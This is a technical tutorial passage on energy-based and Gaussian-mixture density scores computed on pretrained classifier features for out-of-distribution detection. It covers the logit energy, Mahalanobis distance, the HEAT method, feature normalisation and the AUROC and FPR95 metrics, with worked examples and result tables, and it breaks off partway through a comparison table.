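# Energy-based density models on pretrained features, and combining energy terms to detect distribution shift

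## What a density score is and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Density-based detectors estimate how densely the training data fill the space of either raw inputs or a neural network's internal representations, and flag any input that falls where the data are sparse.

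CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has ten classes, including dogs, trucks and horses. A classifier trained on it has one output for each class and none for "none of these", so it gives a photograph of a house number one of the ten labels, and it can do so with high confidence. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a house number from the SVHN dataset to which a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a top probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph. These probabilities come from the softmax function, which turns the classifier's ten raw scores (its logits) into numbers that sum to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding five to all ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits tend to be larger overall for familiar inputs, but softmax discards this overall size. The logit energy,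 a score that keeps it, was −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and −7.11 for the house number. This is only one pair of images, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that the logits contained information that was missing from the classifier's confidence.

The house numbers in SVHN are an easy case for OOD detection. In *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) call OOD inputs near or far according to how close their classes are in meaning to the ID classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, they count CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes in the same format) and TinyImageNet as near-OOD, and SVHN and a set of texture photographs as far-OOD. They place two scene datasets, LSUN and Places, between these groups. The grouping is a judgement about content, and a given network's representations may not match it.

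Those representations come from the backbone, the part of a pretrained network before the final classifying layer. The backbone maps an input x to a feature vector z = φ(x). In ResNet-34, the image network Lafon and colleagues use in their CIFAR experiments, z has 512 coordinates. In the larger ResNet-50, it has 2,048. A post-hoc detector leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and fits a separate model to the feature vectors of the ID training data, so the classifier keeps its accuracy and the large network doesn't need retraining.

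From here on, a detector counts as post-hoc only if it also uses no OOD examples. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, argue that this avoids researcher bias in the choice of outliers. Lafon and colleagues add that a representative collection of outliers is arguably impossible, since OOD inputs can lie anywhere outside the training distribution. But excluding outliers can reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifier with a large pool of web images as outliers, the average share of OOD test images that the detector missed fell from 33% to about 3%. It is unclear how far such a gain carries over to inputs unlike the pool, which is why many researchers accept the harder setting.

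### Density, energy and the normalising constant

A probability density p(z) assigns a non-negative number to every point in a space. Its integral over a region is the probability that a sample lands there, and its integral over the whole space is one. A density-based detector fits p to ID features, then flags an input when log p(z) falls below a threshold set on held-out ID data. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes this as a standard approach. The intuition is that a classifier had few or no training examples in a low-density region, so its output there deserves little trust.

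An energy-based model writes the density as

p(z) = exp(−E(z)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(z)) dz.

The log density is log p(z) = −E(z) − log Z, where E is the energy and Z is the normalising constant. Energy is low where data are probable and high where they are rare, so a high energy counts as evidence for OOD. In one dimension, E(z) = z²/2 gives Z = √(2π) ≈ 2.51, and p(z) is the standard normal bell curve. This form is flexible because E can be any function for which Z is finite, including a neural network with a single output. However, Z is hard to compute. For a neural energy over 512 coordinates there is no formula, and a grid with ten values per coordinate would have 10⁵¹² points.

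Ranking by one model does not need Z. Suppose the model gives point a an energy of 2 and point b an energy of 5. Then

p(a) / p(b) = (e⁻² / Z) / (e⁻⁵ / Z) = e³ ≈ 20,

and a is twenty times as dense as b whatever Z may be. A threshold on energy therefore makes exactly the same decisions as the matching threshold on density.

The normalizing constant can matter again when models are combined. Suppose a second model gives point a an energy of 6 and point b an energy of 4, and each point's score is the average of its two densities. If both models' constants equal 1, a scores 0.069 and b scores 0.013, so b looks more unusual. If the first model's constant is 55 instead, a drops to 0.0025 and b to 0.0092, so a looks more unusual even though no energy has changed. Multiplying the densities avoids this problem, because the logarithm of the product is −(E₁ + E₂) minus two constants that are the same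 for every point. Lafon and colleagues subtract each energy's training-set mean and divide by its standard deviation before combining several energies. Subtracting the mean removes log Z and any other constant, and by convention sets each energy's training-set average to zero.

### AUROC and FPR95

Published comparisons mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means "judged ID", so an accepted OOD input is a false positive. Lower FPR95 is better, and random scoring gives 95%.

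Take ten energies, five for each kind of input:

| Source | Energies |
|---|---|
| ID | 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 4.0 |
| OOD | 2.1, 3.2, 3.8, 4.6, 5.5 |

AUROC is the fraction of the 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input has the higher energy. The OOD energy 2.1 exceeds three of the ID energies, 3.2 and 3.8 each exceed four, and 4.6 and 5.5 each exceed all five. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.84. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID inputs. Accepting four of the five gives only 80%, so the threshold has to rise to 4.0 to accept all five. Three of the five OOD inputs fall below 4.0, so FPR95 is 60%.

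If the stray ID energy is 2.5 instead of 4.0, AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.92 and FPR95 falls from 60% to 20%. FPR95 depends on the most unusual few per cent of the ID data, while AUROC averages over all pairs. One can even improve while the other worsens. On SVHN, replacing softmax confidence with the logit energy cut Liu and colleagues' FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Over their six OOD datasets, the average FPR95, which their paper led with, improved by 18 points, and the average AUROC improved by one.

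The next table compares the logit energy with a Gaussian mixture (a density made of one bell-shaped cluster per class). Lafon and colleagues measured both on the same CIFAR-10 network. All values are percentages.

| Score | CIFAR-100 (near), FPR95 | CIFAR-100 (near), AUROC | SVHN (far), FPR95 | SVHN (far), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 52.6 | 89.0 | 0.9 | 99.8 |
| Logit energy | 48.4 | 86.9 | 4.9 | 99.0 |

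The detector with an AUROC of 89% still accepts more than half of the near-OOD images. Lafon and colleagues combine the Gaussian mixture with the logit energy because they consider the mixture the stronger score on far-OOD and the logit energy the stronger on near-OOD. Here, the mixture is stronger on far-OOD by both AUROC and FPR95. On near-OOD, the logit energy is stronger by FPR95 but weaker by AUROC, so the case for complementary strengths is somewhat weaker than it first looks.

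### Why density moved from pixels to features

A generative model trained directly on images can assign higher likelihood, on average, to images from another dataset than to its own training images, contrary to what researchers had expected for some years. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that yields an exact likelihood for each image. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 and test images 3.464, while SVHN house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389.

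A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image, wrongly in favor of SVHN. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause the gap. A model trained on clothing photographs likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and the reversal also appeared with PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

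Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's are less spread out, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The bell curve from above shows how this works. With E(z) = z²/2, data of variance 1 around zero have an average energy of 0.5, and these are the data for which the model is exactly right. A different dataset with the same centre and variance 0.25 has an average energy of 0.125, and so looks more normal than the training data do. For images, the paper expands the log-likelihood to second order around a shared mean μ:

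E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(μ) · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) }

In this line only, E with a subscript denotes an average over a dataset, and Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix. In a simplified Glow, whose transformation changes volume by the same factor everywhere, the curvature of log p is negative. The measured variances make the difference in spread negative too, in all three colour channels, so the product is positive for practically any setting of the network's weights. The paper describes the approximation as crude, and it covers only this restricted class of flows. However, greying the images, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood, as the approximation predicts. The bell curve also suggests a deeper problem, which is that even an exact density can mislead.

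Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this failure to the flows' layers, which raise the likelihood by predicting some pixels from their neighbours. A flow trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit well, and large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict. Such a model learns local pixel patterns but very little about what the images depict.

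To fix this, they trained the same type of flow on the 1,792-dimensional output of EfficientNet, a network pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset. ID data now received the higher likelihood on average in every pairing they tried. AUROC came close to 100% with house numbers (SVHN) or celebrity faces as the ID data, but reached only 73% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Lower dimension alone is a poor explanation for the improvement, because the features still have more than half as many dimensions as the images, which have 3,072.

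Diffusion models show the same pattern as flows. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a modern diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images, while one trained on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier separates the two sets far better. The plain Gaussian mixture in the table above reaches 99.8% on this pair. Its backbone was trained on the CIFAR-10 classes, whereas EfficientNet was trained on ImageNet's, which may explain much of the gap between 99.8% and the 73% reached with EfficientNet. The density models also differ, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the backbone.

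Another experiment by Ding and colleagues isolates the effect of the backbone more clearly, because they held the density model fixed and changed the features. With ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD datasets, their diffusion model averaged an AUROC of 63.8% on features from MAE, 87.2% on DINO and 93.2% on DINOv2, three image networks that learn without labels. On MAE features it scored 41.4% against iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, which is worse than chance and the same failure seen with density models on pixels. Features help when they arrange images by content, which some backbones don't do.

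With the strongest recent backbones, the density model may matter less than the features. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared a single Gaussian with a small diffusion-based detector across 59 pairings of backbone and task in vision and language. On weaker backbones, the better detector varied by dataset, but on the largest ones the gap became negligible. The diffusion-based detector reached 94.3% on the near-OOD pair CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, using frozen features from the DINOv3-L network and no class labels. The study did not include a learned energy correction, but its results suggest that the largest backbones leave a more elaborate density less room to improve detection than it had in 2023.

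### Where the method comes from

Refusing to predict where the training density is low goes back at least to Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection. The usual reference for energy-based learning is a 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues, which treats a model as a function that gives low values to observed data and higher values to everything else. In 2018 Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features, one for each class with a shared covariance matrix, and scored an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Liu and colleagues added the logit energy in 2020. In *HEAT*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Lafon, Rambour and Thome (2022) combined the two approaches by training a neural energy that corrects a Gaussian mixture on features. Lafon and colleagues used the same acronym for a longer ICML 2023 paper, in which they corrected several starting densities and composed the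 results into a single energy. The workshop text reappeared without the acronym as *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Rambour and Thome, 2024).

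## Preparing the features and fitting the starting densities

HEAT begins with a simple starting density, which the HEAT papers call the prior, and corrects it with a learned energy. Lafon and colleagues use two starting densities. One is a Gaussian mixture fitted to feature vectors, and the other is computed directly from the classifier's logits and needs no fitting. Either can be used alone as a detector. The Gaussian mixture in particular can perform well or poorly on the same network, depending on how the features are prepared.

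### Choosing a layer and pooling it

Most detectors use the pre-logits, the output of the second-to-last layer, which *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes as a frequent choice. Earlier, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scored an input at several layers and combined the scores with weights from a logistic regression. A logistic regression learns from two groups, so fitting these weights requires OOD inputs or something made to resemble them. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write that the field has since moved to using only the pre-logits.

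In a convolutional network such as ResNet, the last block produces a small grid of values per channel, one for each region of the image. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and the feature vector z is the list of these means. This loses the variation within each grid. Channels with the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0, 8 both average 2, although the first responds equally in every region and the second in only one. Their standard deviations are 0 and about 3.5.

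Lafon and colleagues compute a second vector from the standard deviation of each channel and fit a separate Gaussian mixture to it, because they hypothesised that the values before pooling hold more information relevant to OOD detection. The results were mixed with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, where standard-deviation pooling cut FPR95 on LSUN scenes from 47.1% to 32.2% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 52.6% to 58.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it raised the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 66.2% to 70.0%. It seems less useful as a replacement than as an additional score, which is how they use it.

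### Scaling features to unit length

A Gaussian score measures the Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates (the formula is given with the mixture below). The score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify at least as well. Müller and Hein compare two vision transformers on NINCO, an OOD dataset from which its creators removed ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B has an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%, but the Mahalanobis score on its features has an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT trained with the augreg recipe has a lower accuracy of 84.5% but a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

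They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. Samples from a Gaussian in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. For example, SwinV2-B's features have 1,024 coordinates. The squared length of a standard normal sample with that many coordinates is a sum of 1,024 terms that each average 1, so its length is close to √1024 = 32, and more than 99% of samples have lengths between 30 and 34. The lengths of SwinV2-B's real features vary far more than those of samples from its fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes, and their distribution has heavy tails.

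The Gaussian score also assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix. To test this, Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions in feature space, then averaged the squared relative difference. Perfect agreement would give 0. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and DeiT3, another transformer, scored 0.24, while the augreg ViT scored 0.05.

On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score was high for inputs with long feature vectors and low for inputs with short ones, whether they were ID or OOD. An OOD image that activates the network weakly has a short feature vector, so it is classified as ID. Black and single-colour images activate the network weakly, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes fail on synthetic images that should be easy to detect. On 17 tests with such synthetic images, where an FPR95 of 10% or more counts as a failure, the Mahalanobis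 score failed 10 on SwinV2-B and 14 on a ViT trained with CLIP.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length,

ẑ = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each test input. This brought SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO down from 58.2% to 31.3% and its variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. The failures on the 17 synthetic tests disappeared for both networks. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

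Scaling made three of the 44 networks worse. Two were augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths were already regular, and the third was a ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Lafon and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 for their ImageNet experiments, though not necessarily with the same weights. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Müller and Hein found that scaling lowered FPR95 only slightly on a ResNet-34, from 76.6% to 74.5%. So the evidence for scaling is strong in general but limited for the older convolutional networks used to produce HEAT's results.

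Scaling the features to length one puts them on the surface of a sphere, while a Gaussian also assigns density to points inside and outside it. The fitted Gaussian can still rank inputs well, but samples drawn from it generally don't have unit length, so they don't look exactly like real features.

### Extreme training features

Some training features lie far from the rest in one or more coordinates, close to where OOD features fall. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) clip these values and leave test features unchanged. For each coordinate, they compute the mean over the training set and a chosen percentile of the absolute deviations from it. If a training value is further from the mean than this percentile, they move it to exactly that distance on the same side. For example, if the mean is 2.0 and the percentile is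 1.5, a training value of 6.0 becomes 3.5.

With ImageNet as the ID data and a ResNet-50 backbone, clipping lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.4%. SSD, a Gaussian score, gained much less. They suggest that its stronger assumptions fit poorly with their clipping boundaries. A simpler possible reason is that a few stray training features affect a Gaussian score much less, because it uses the features only through their means and covariance. A nearest-neighbour score compares an input with individual training features, so one stray feature can make a nearby OOD input look normal.

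Clipping test features as well can make a Gaussian score much less accurate. ReAct (2021) truncates unusually large activations inside the network. In Liu, Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding ReAct to SSD raised its average FPR95 on four OOD datasets from 42.3% to 55.7%. For a Gaussian starting density, scaling features to unit length is the first step to try, and clipping offers little benefit.

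### The Gaussian mixture

The mixture has one Gaussian per class. Suppose that there are N training features z₁, …, z_N in d dimensions, with class labels y₁, …, y_N, and that N_c of them belong to class c. Write ∑ for a sum and S for the shared covariance matrix. Lafon, Rambour and Thome give the estimates as

π_c = N_c / N

μ_c = (1/N_c) ∑_{i: y_i = c} z_i

S = (1/N) ∑_c ∑_{i: y_i = c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

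Here π_c is the weight of class c and μ_c is its mean. Fitting takes one pass for the means and one for the covariance, with no gradient descent. The density of class c at a point z is

k · exp(−½ D_c(z)²), where D_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and D_c is the Mahalanobis distance to that class. The factor k depends only on d and the determinant of S, so it is the same for every class. The mixture density q(z) is the weighted sum of the class densities, and taking minus its logarithm gives

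−log q(z) = −log ∑_c π_c exp(−½ D_c(z)²) − log k.

The last term is a constant, which does not affect ranking. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all classes have the same size, so the weights contribute only a constant as well. What remains is the energy that Lafon and colleagues use:

E_GMM(z) = −log ∑_c exp(−½ D_c(z)²).

The shorter paper by Lafon, Rambour and Thome omits the ½, which is equivalent to halving the covariance matrix. Both papers rescale this energy by a temperature of 1,000, a setting that matters mainly for training the correction.

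Many detectors skip the sum and use only the distance to the nearest class, which makes very little difference in high dimensions. With C classes, E_GMM is never above ½D² for the nearest class and never more than log C below it. The squared distance of a training feature to its own class mean averages exactly d, the trace of S⁻¹S. With 512 dimensions, ½D² is therefore around 256 for ordinary ID data, while skipping the sum changes the energy by at most 2.3 for ten classes.

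A two-dimensional example shows what the shared covariance does. Class A has four training points at (±1, ±1), so its mean is (0, 0) and its covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 1. Class B has four points at (±3, 6 ± 1), so its mean is (0, 6) and its covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The shared matrix S is the average of these two matrices, so its diagonal entries are 5 and 1.

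Now score two new points, (5, 0) and (0, 3). In ordinary distance, (5, 0) is further from the nearest class mean, at 5 against 3. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, (5, 0) gets 5²/5 = 5 from class A, and (0, 3) gets 3²/1 = 9 from either class. The energies are

E(5, 0) = −log(e^−2.5 + e^−20.5) ≈ 2.5

E(0, 3) = −log(e^−4.5 + e^−4.5) ≈ 3.8

and (0, 3), in the gap between the classes, is the more unusual point. The next table compares this with two other ways of fitting Gaussians to the same eight points. The energies leave out constants, so they are comparable only within a row.

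| Fit | Energy at (5, 0) | Energy at (0, 3) | More unusual point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class, shared covariance | 2.5 | 3.8 | (0, 3) |
| One Gaussian per class, separate covariances | 12.5 | 4.2 | (5, 0) |
| A single Gaussian for all the data | 3.0 | 0.0 | (5, 0) |

A single Gaussian fails because its centre is (0, 3), where there are no data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the shared covariance is a weighted average of the class covariances and differs from the covariance of the whole dataset, which also includes the spread between class means.

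With separate covariances, (5, 0) is extremely unusual, because class A is compact and the point lies five of its standard deviations from its mean. With the shared covariance, the point looks less unusual, because class B's horizontal spread inflates the horizontal variance. Müller and Hein found a similar mismatch in SwinV2-B, where a shared covariance was too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

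### Why the classes share a covariance matrix

Separate covariances can describe the classes better, but the classes share one when there is too little data to estimate each separately. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ResNet-34 features have 512 dimensions. Once the class mean is subtracted, 500 points span at most 499 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 13 or more directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. ImageNet has the same problem with ResNet-50, because a class has at most 1,300 training images and the features have 2,048 dimensions.

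Pooling the classes solves this. We subtract each image's class mean and then estimate one shared matrix from all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, which are ample for 512 dimensions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) makes the same argument from the rank of the matrix. Sharing also reduces the number of values to estimate from over 13 million, for a hundred separate symmetric 512 × 512 matrices, to 131,328.

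Having more images than dimensions guarantees that the estimated covariance matrix has an inverse, but not that the inverse is accurate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.46 to 1.74, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by these estimates, so it would more than double them in the directions where the variance is most underestimated. With 50,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.81 to 1.21.

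Another drawback of separate covariances is that the factor k differs between classes, so the score must include half the log determinant of each class's matrix as well as the distance. In the example above, this term adds ½ log 9 ≈ 1.1 to class B's energy.

The shared fit is stable even with little data. When Lafon and colleagues fitted the mixture on 10% of CIFAR-100, about 50 images per class, AUROC was only 0.3 points lower than with the full dataset. Having few parameters also limits how much more data can improve the fit, and a learned correction is meant to make up for this. Richer mixtures are one alternative, but Müller and Hein write that these have worked only on small datasets with changes to the network's training, and that nobody has yet made them work as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale.

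### Lee and colleagues' detector and SSD

The choice of Gaussians with a shared covariance also has a theoretical motive. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces it to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method of classification. Expand the squared distance in the exponent for class c:

log π_c − ½ D_c(z)² = ℓ_c(z) − ½ zᵀS⁻¹z, where ℓ_c(z) = μ_cᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

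The term ½ zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the probability of each class given z. That probability is then a softmax over the ℓ_c, which are linear in z, like the logits of a network's last layer. If the features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the result is therefore a softmax classifier.

Many non-Gaussian feature distributions lead to the same softmax classifier, so good classification doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues had some empirical support for the Gaussian assumption. According to the survey, assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was at least as accurate as using the softmax. This tests whether the Gaussians separate the classes, which is a weaker requirement than describing the density away from the classes.

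After finding the nearest class, their full detector also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to that class, then scores the altered image. Lafon, Rambour and Thome note that the value of ε was chosen to separate ID inputs from OOD or adversarially altered ones. They omit both this step and the use of several layers, as do most later uses of the method.

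SSD, published by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal in 2021, applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from networks trained without class labels. The networks learn by contrastive training, which gives similar features to altered copies of the same image. This training already uses unit-length vectors, so SSD scales its features to unit length by default. Lafon, Rambour and Thome note that the SSD paper never presented this scaling as essential.

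Scaling features to unit length can be essential. For a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, one of the networks Müller and Hein tested, it reduced the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 95.5%, no better than random scoring, to 44.5%. One likely explanation is that this kind of training depends only on the direction of a feature vector, which leaves its length free to vary.

In the HEAT papers, SSD (or SSD+) means the Mahalanobis score on unit-length features of an ordinary classifier. Lafon and colleagues' CIFAR results for SSD+ and the uncorrected Gaussian mixture are practically identical, as expected, because the mixture's sum over classes differs little from SSD+'s use of the nearest class.

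### The logit energy

The other starting density needs only the classifier's last layer. This layer computes a logit f_c(z) = w_c · z + b_c for each class, and the softmax probabilities are

p(c | z) = exp(f_c(z)) / ∑_k exp(f_k(z)).

Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat it Like One*, proposed treating exp(f_c) as an unnormalised joint density of the input and the class. Written for features, this is p(z, c) = exp(f_c(z)) / Z. Summing over the classes gives

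p(z) = ∑_c exp(f_c(z)) / Z,

so the energy is

E_L(z) = −log ∑_c exp(f_c(z)).

Dividing p(z, c) by p(z) gives the softmax, so this density is consistent with the classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues also trained their network to give its training images a high p(x). Liu, Owens and colleagues later used the same formula as an OOD score on classifiers without such training, and Lafon and colleagues follow them.

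The expansion from linear discriminant analysis shows how the two starting energies are related. If a classifier's logits were exactly the ℓ_c of a Gaussian mixture, then, up to a constant,

E_GMM(z) = E_L(z) + ½ zᵀS⁻¹z.

The logit energy lacks the term that cancelled in the softmax, and that term is what makes the Gaussian energy rise in every direction away from the data. In the two-class example, leaving out the equal class weights, the logits are ℓ_A = 0 and ℓ_B = 6z₂ − 18, where z₂ is the vertical coordinate.

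| Point | Logit energy | Missing term | Gaussian mixture energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6), the mean of class B | −18.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| (0, 3), between the classes | −0.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| (5, 0), beside class A | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 100), far beyond class B | −582 | 5,000 | 4,418 |

The logit energy is higher in the gap between the classes than at class B's mean. But it is lowest at (0, 100), far from any training point, because class B's logit keeps growing in that direction and the classifier gives class A an ever smaller probability. A real network's logits don't come from a fitted Gaussian mixture, but they are also linear in z. The integral of exp(−E_L) over an unbounded feature space is therefore infinite, so E_L defines a proper density only if z is restricted to a bounded region.

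### Why classification does not determine the logit energy

Section 1's example of adding the same number to all logits has a more serious version, in which the number depends on the input. Take any function g(z) and add it to every logit. The softmax becomes

exp(f_c + g) / ∑_k exp(f_k + g) = exp(f_c) / ∑_k exp(f_k),

because exp(g) cancels. The energy becomes

−log ∑_c exp(f_c + g) = E_L(z) − g(z).

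The class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss on every training example are unchanged, but the energy has shifted by an arbitrary function. Choosing g = E_L makes the new energy zero for every input, so it carries no information. Choosing g = 2E_L makes the new energy −E_L, which reverses the ranking of all inputs. A classifier's predictions therefore don't determine whether its logit energy is useful.

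Once the features are fixed, a linear last layer allows only shifts of the form g(z) = v · z + a, which come from adding the same vector v to every w_c and the same number a to every b_c. The training data still do not determine v. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1)z for the correct class and p_c z for each other class, and these gradients sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, which stays at its random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the sum towards zero.

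This may be why the logit energy works as well as it does. If the logits of C classes sum to zero, E_L can't exceed −log C, and it reaches that value only when all logits are equal. A low energy then requires at least one class to stand out from the rest. High energy is therefore a sensible warning sign for unfamiliar inputs, although the energy reflects how decisive the classifier is more than how dense the training data are.

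Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the logit energy as "provably aligned with the input density". This claim is too strong for an ordinary classifier, since it holds only if training has fixed g. Their results show how far the score can vary between classifiers. They limit how much any single weight in the last layer can contribute to a logit, both during training and when scoring. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this raised the logit energy's average near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6%, and they report that classification accuracy did not suffer. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC hardly changed, going from 82.50% to 82.52%. The limit also affects the features and the class probabilities, so the CIFAR-10 gain doesn't test the indeterminacy in isolation.

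Even the comparison between the logit energy and softmax confidence depends on the classifier. On Lafon, Rambour and Thome's ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10, the logit energy had a lower near-OOD FPR95 than softmax confidence (45.2% against 57.0%). The order is reversed on the OpenOOD benchmark's ResNet-18 classifiers, whose results Xu and Yang reproduce. With the same ID data and the same pair of near-OOD datasets, FPR95 was 61.3% for the logit energy and 48.2% for softmax confidence. The classifiers differ in both architecture and training recipe, but some instability of this kind is unsurprising because g affects the logit energy and not softmax confidence.

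### Where each score is stronger

The table below shows the results of Lafon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison from section 1 on four more OOD datasets. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent. The average also includes CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

| OOD dataset | Logit energy | Gaussian mixture, average pooling | Gaussian mixture, standard-deviation pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (near) | 41.9 / 88.2 | 50.9 / 89.5 | 50.6 / 87.9 |
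| LSUN | 33.7 / 92.6 | 47.1 / 92.4 | 32.2 / 94.5 |
| Places | 35.7 / 91.0 | 46.4 / 91.2 | 38.5 / 91.8 |
| Textures (far) | 30.7 / 92.9 | 13.1 / 97.8 | 13.8 / 97.6 |
| Average of six | 32.6 / 91.8 | 35.1 / 93.3 | 32.7 / 92.7 |

On Textures, the Gaussian mixture with average pooling accepts 13.1% of OOD images, while the logit energy accepts 30.7%. On TinyImageNet, the logit energy accepts fewer (41.9% against 50.9%), but the mixture has the higher AUROC, as it did on CIFAR-100.

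The two scores split this way partly because they use different numbers of directions. The ten logits are linear functions of 512 coordinates, so a feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logit energy. Photographs of textures may differ from CIFAR-10 largely in those directions, where the Gaussian mixture would detect the difference.

Because the mixture measures variation in every direction, it can miss an input that differs in only a few. If the features were Gaussian with 512 dimensions, the squared distance from an ID input to its class mean would average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Shifting an input by four standard deviations in a single direction adds only 16 to this average, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Shifting it by half a standard deviation in all 512 directions adds 128, which stands out clearly.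 A near-OOD image may well be unusual in only a few directions. If the classifier uses those directions, the logit energy is more likely to detect the image.

Ren and colleagues addressed this weakness in 2021 with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring class, and subtract its squared distance from the distance to the nearest class. Variation that both models treat alike then largely cancels. In Müller and Hein's tests on 44 networks, the relative distance did slightly better than the plain distance on raw features, with an average FPR95 of 41.8% against 42.5%, but worse on unit-length features, at 38.9% against 34.9%.

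Results on newer backbones further weaken the case for complementary strengths. The next table gives Müller and Hein's FPR95 for three networks, with ImageNet as the ID data. SSB-hard is a near-OOD dataset.

| Network | Score | SSB-hard (near) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Logit energy | 47.8 | 39.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Mahalanobis, raw features | 53.8 | 30.4 |
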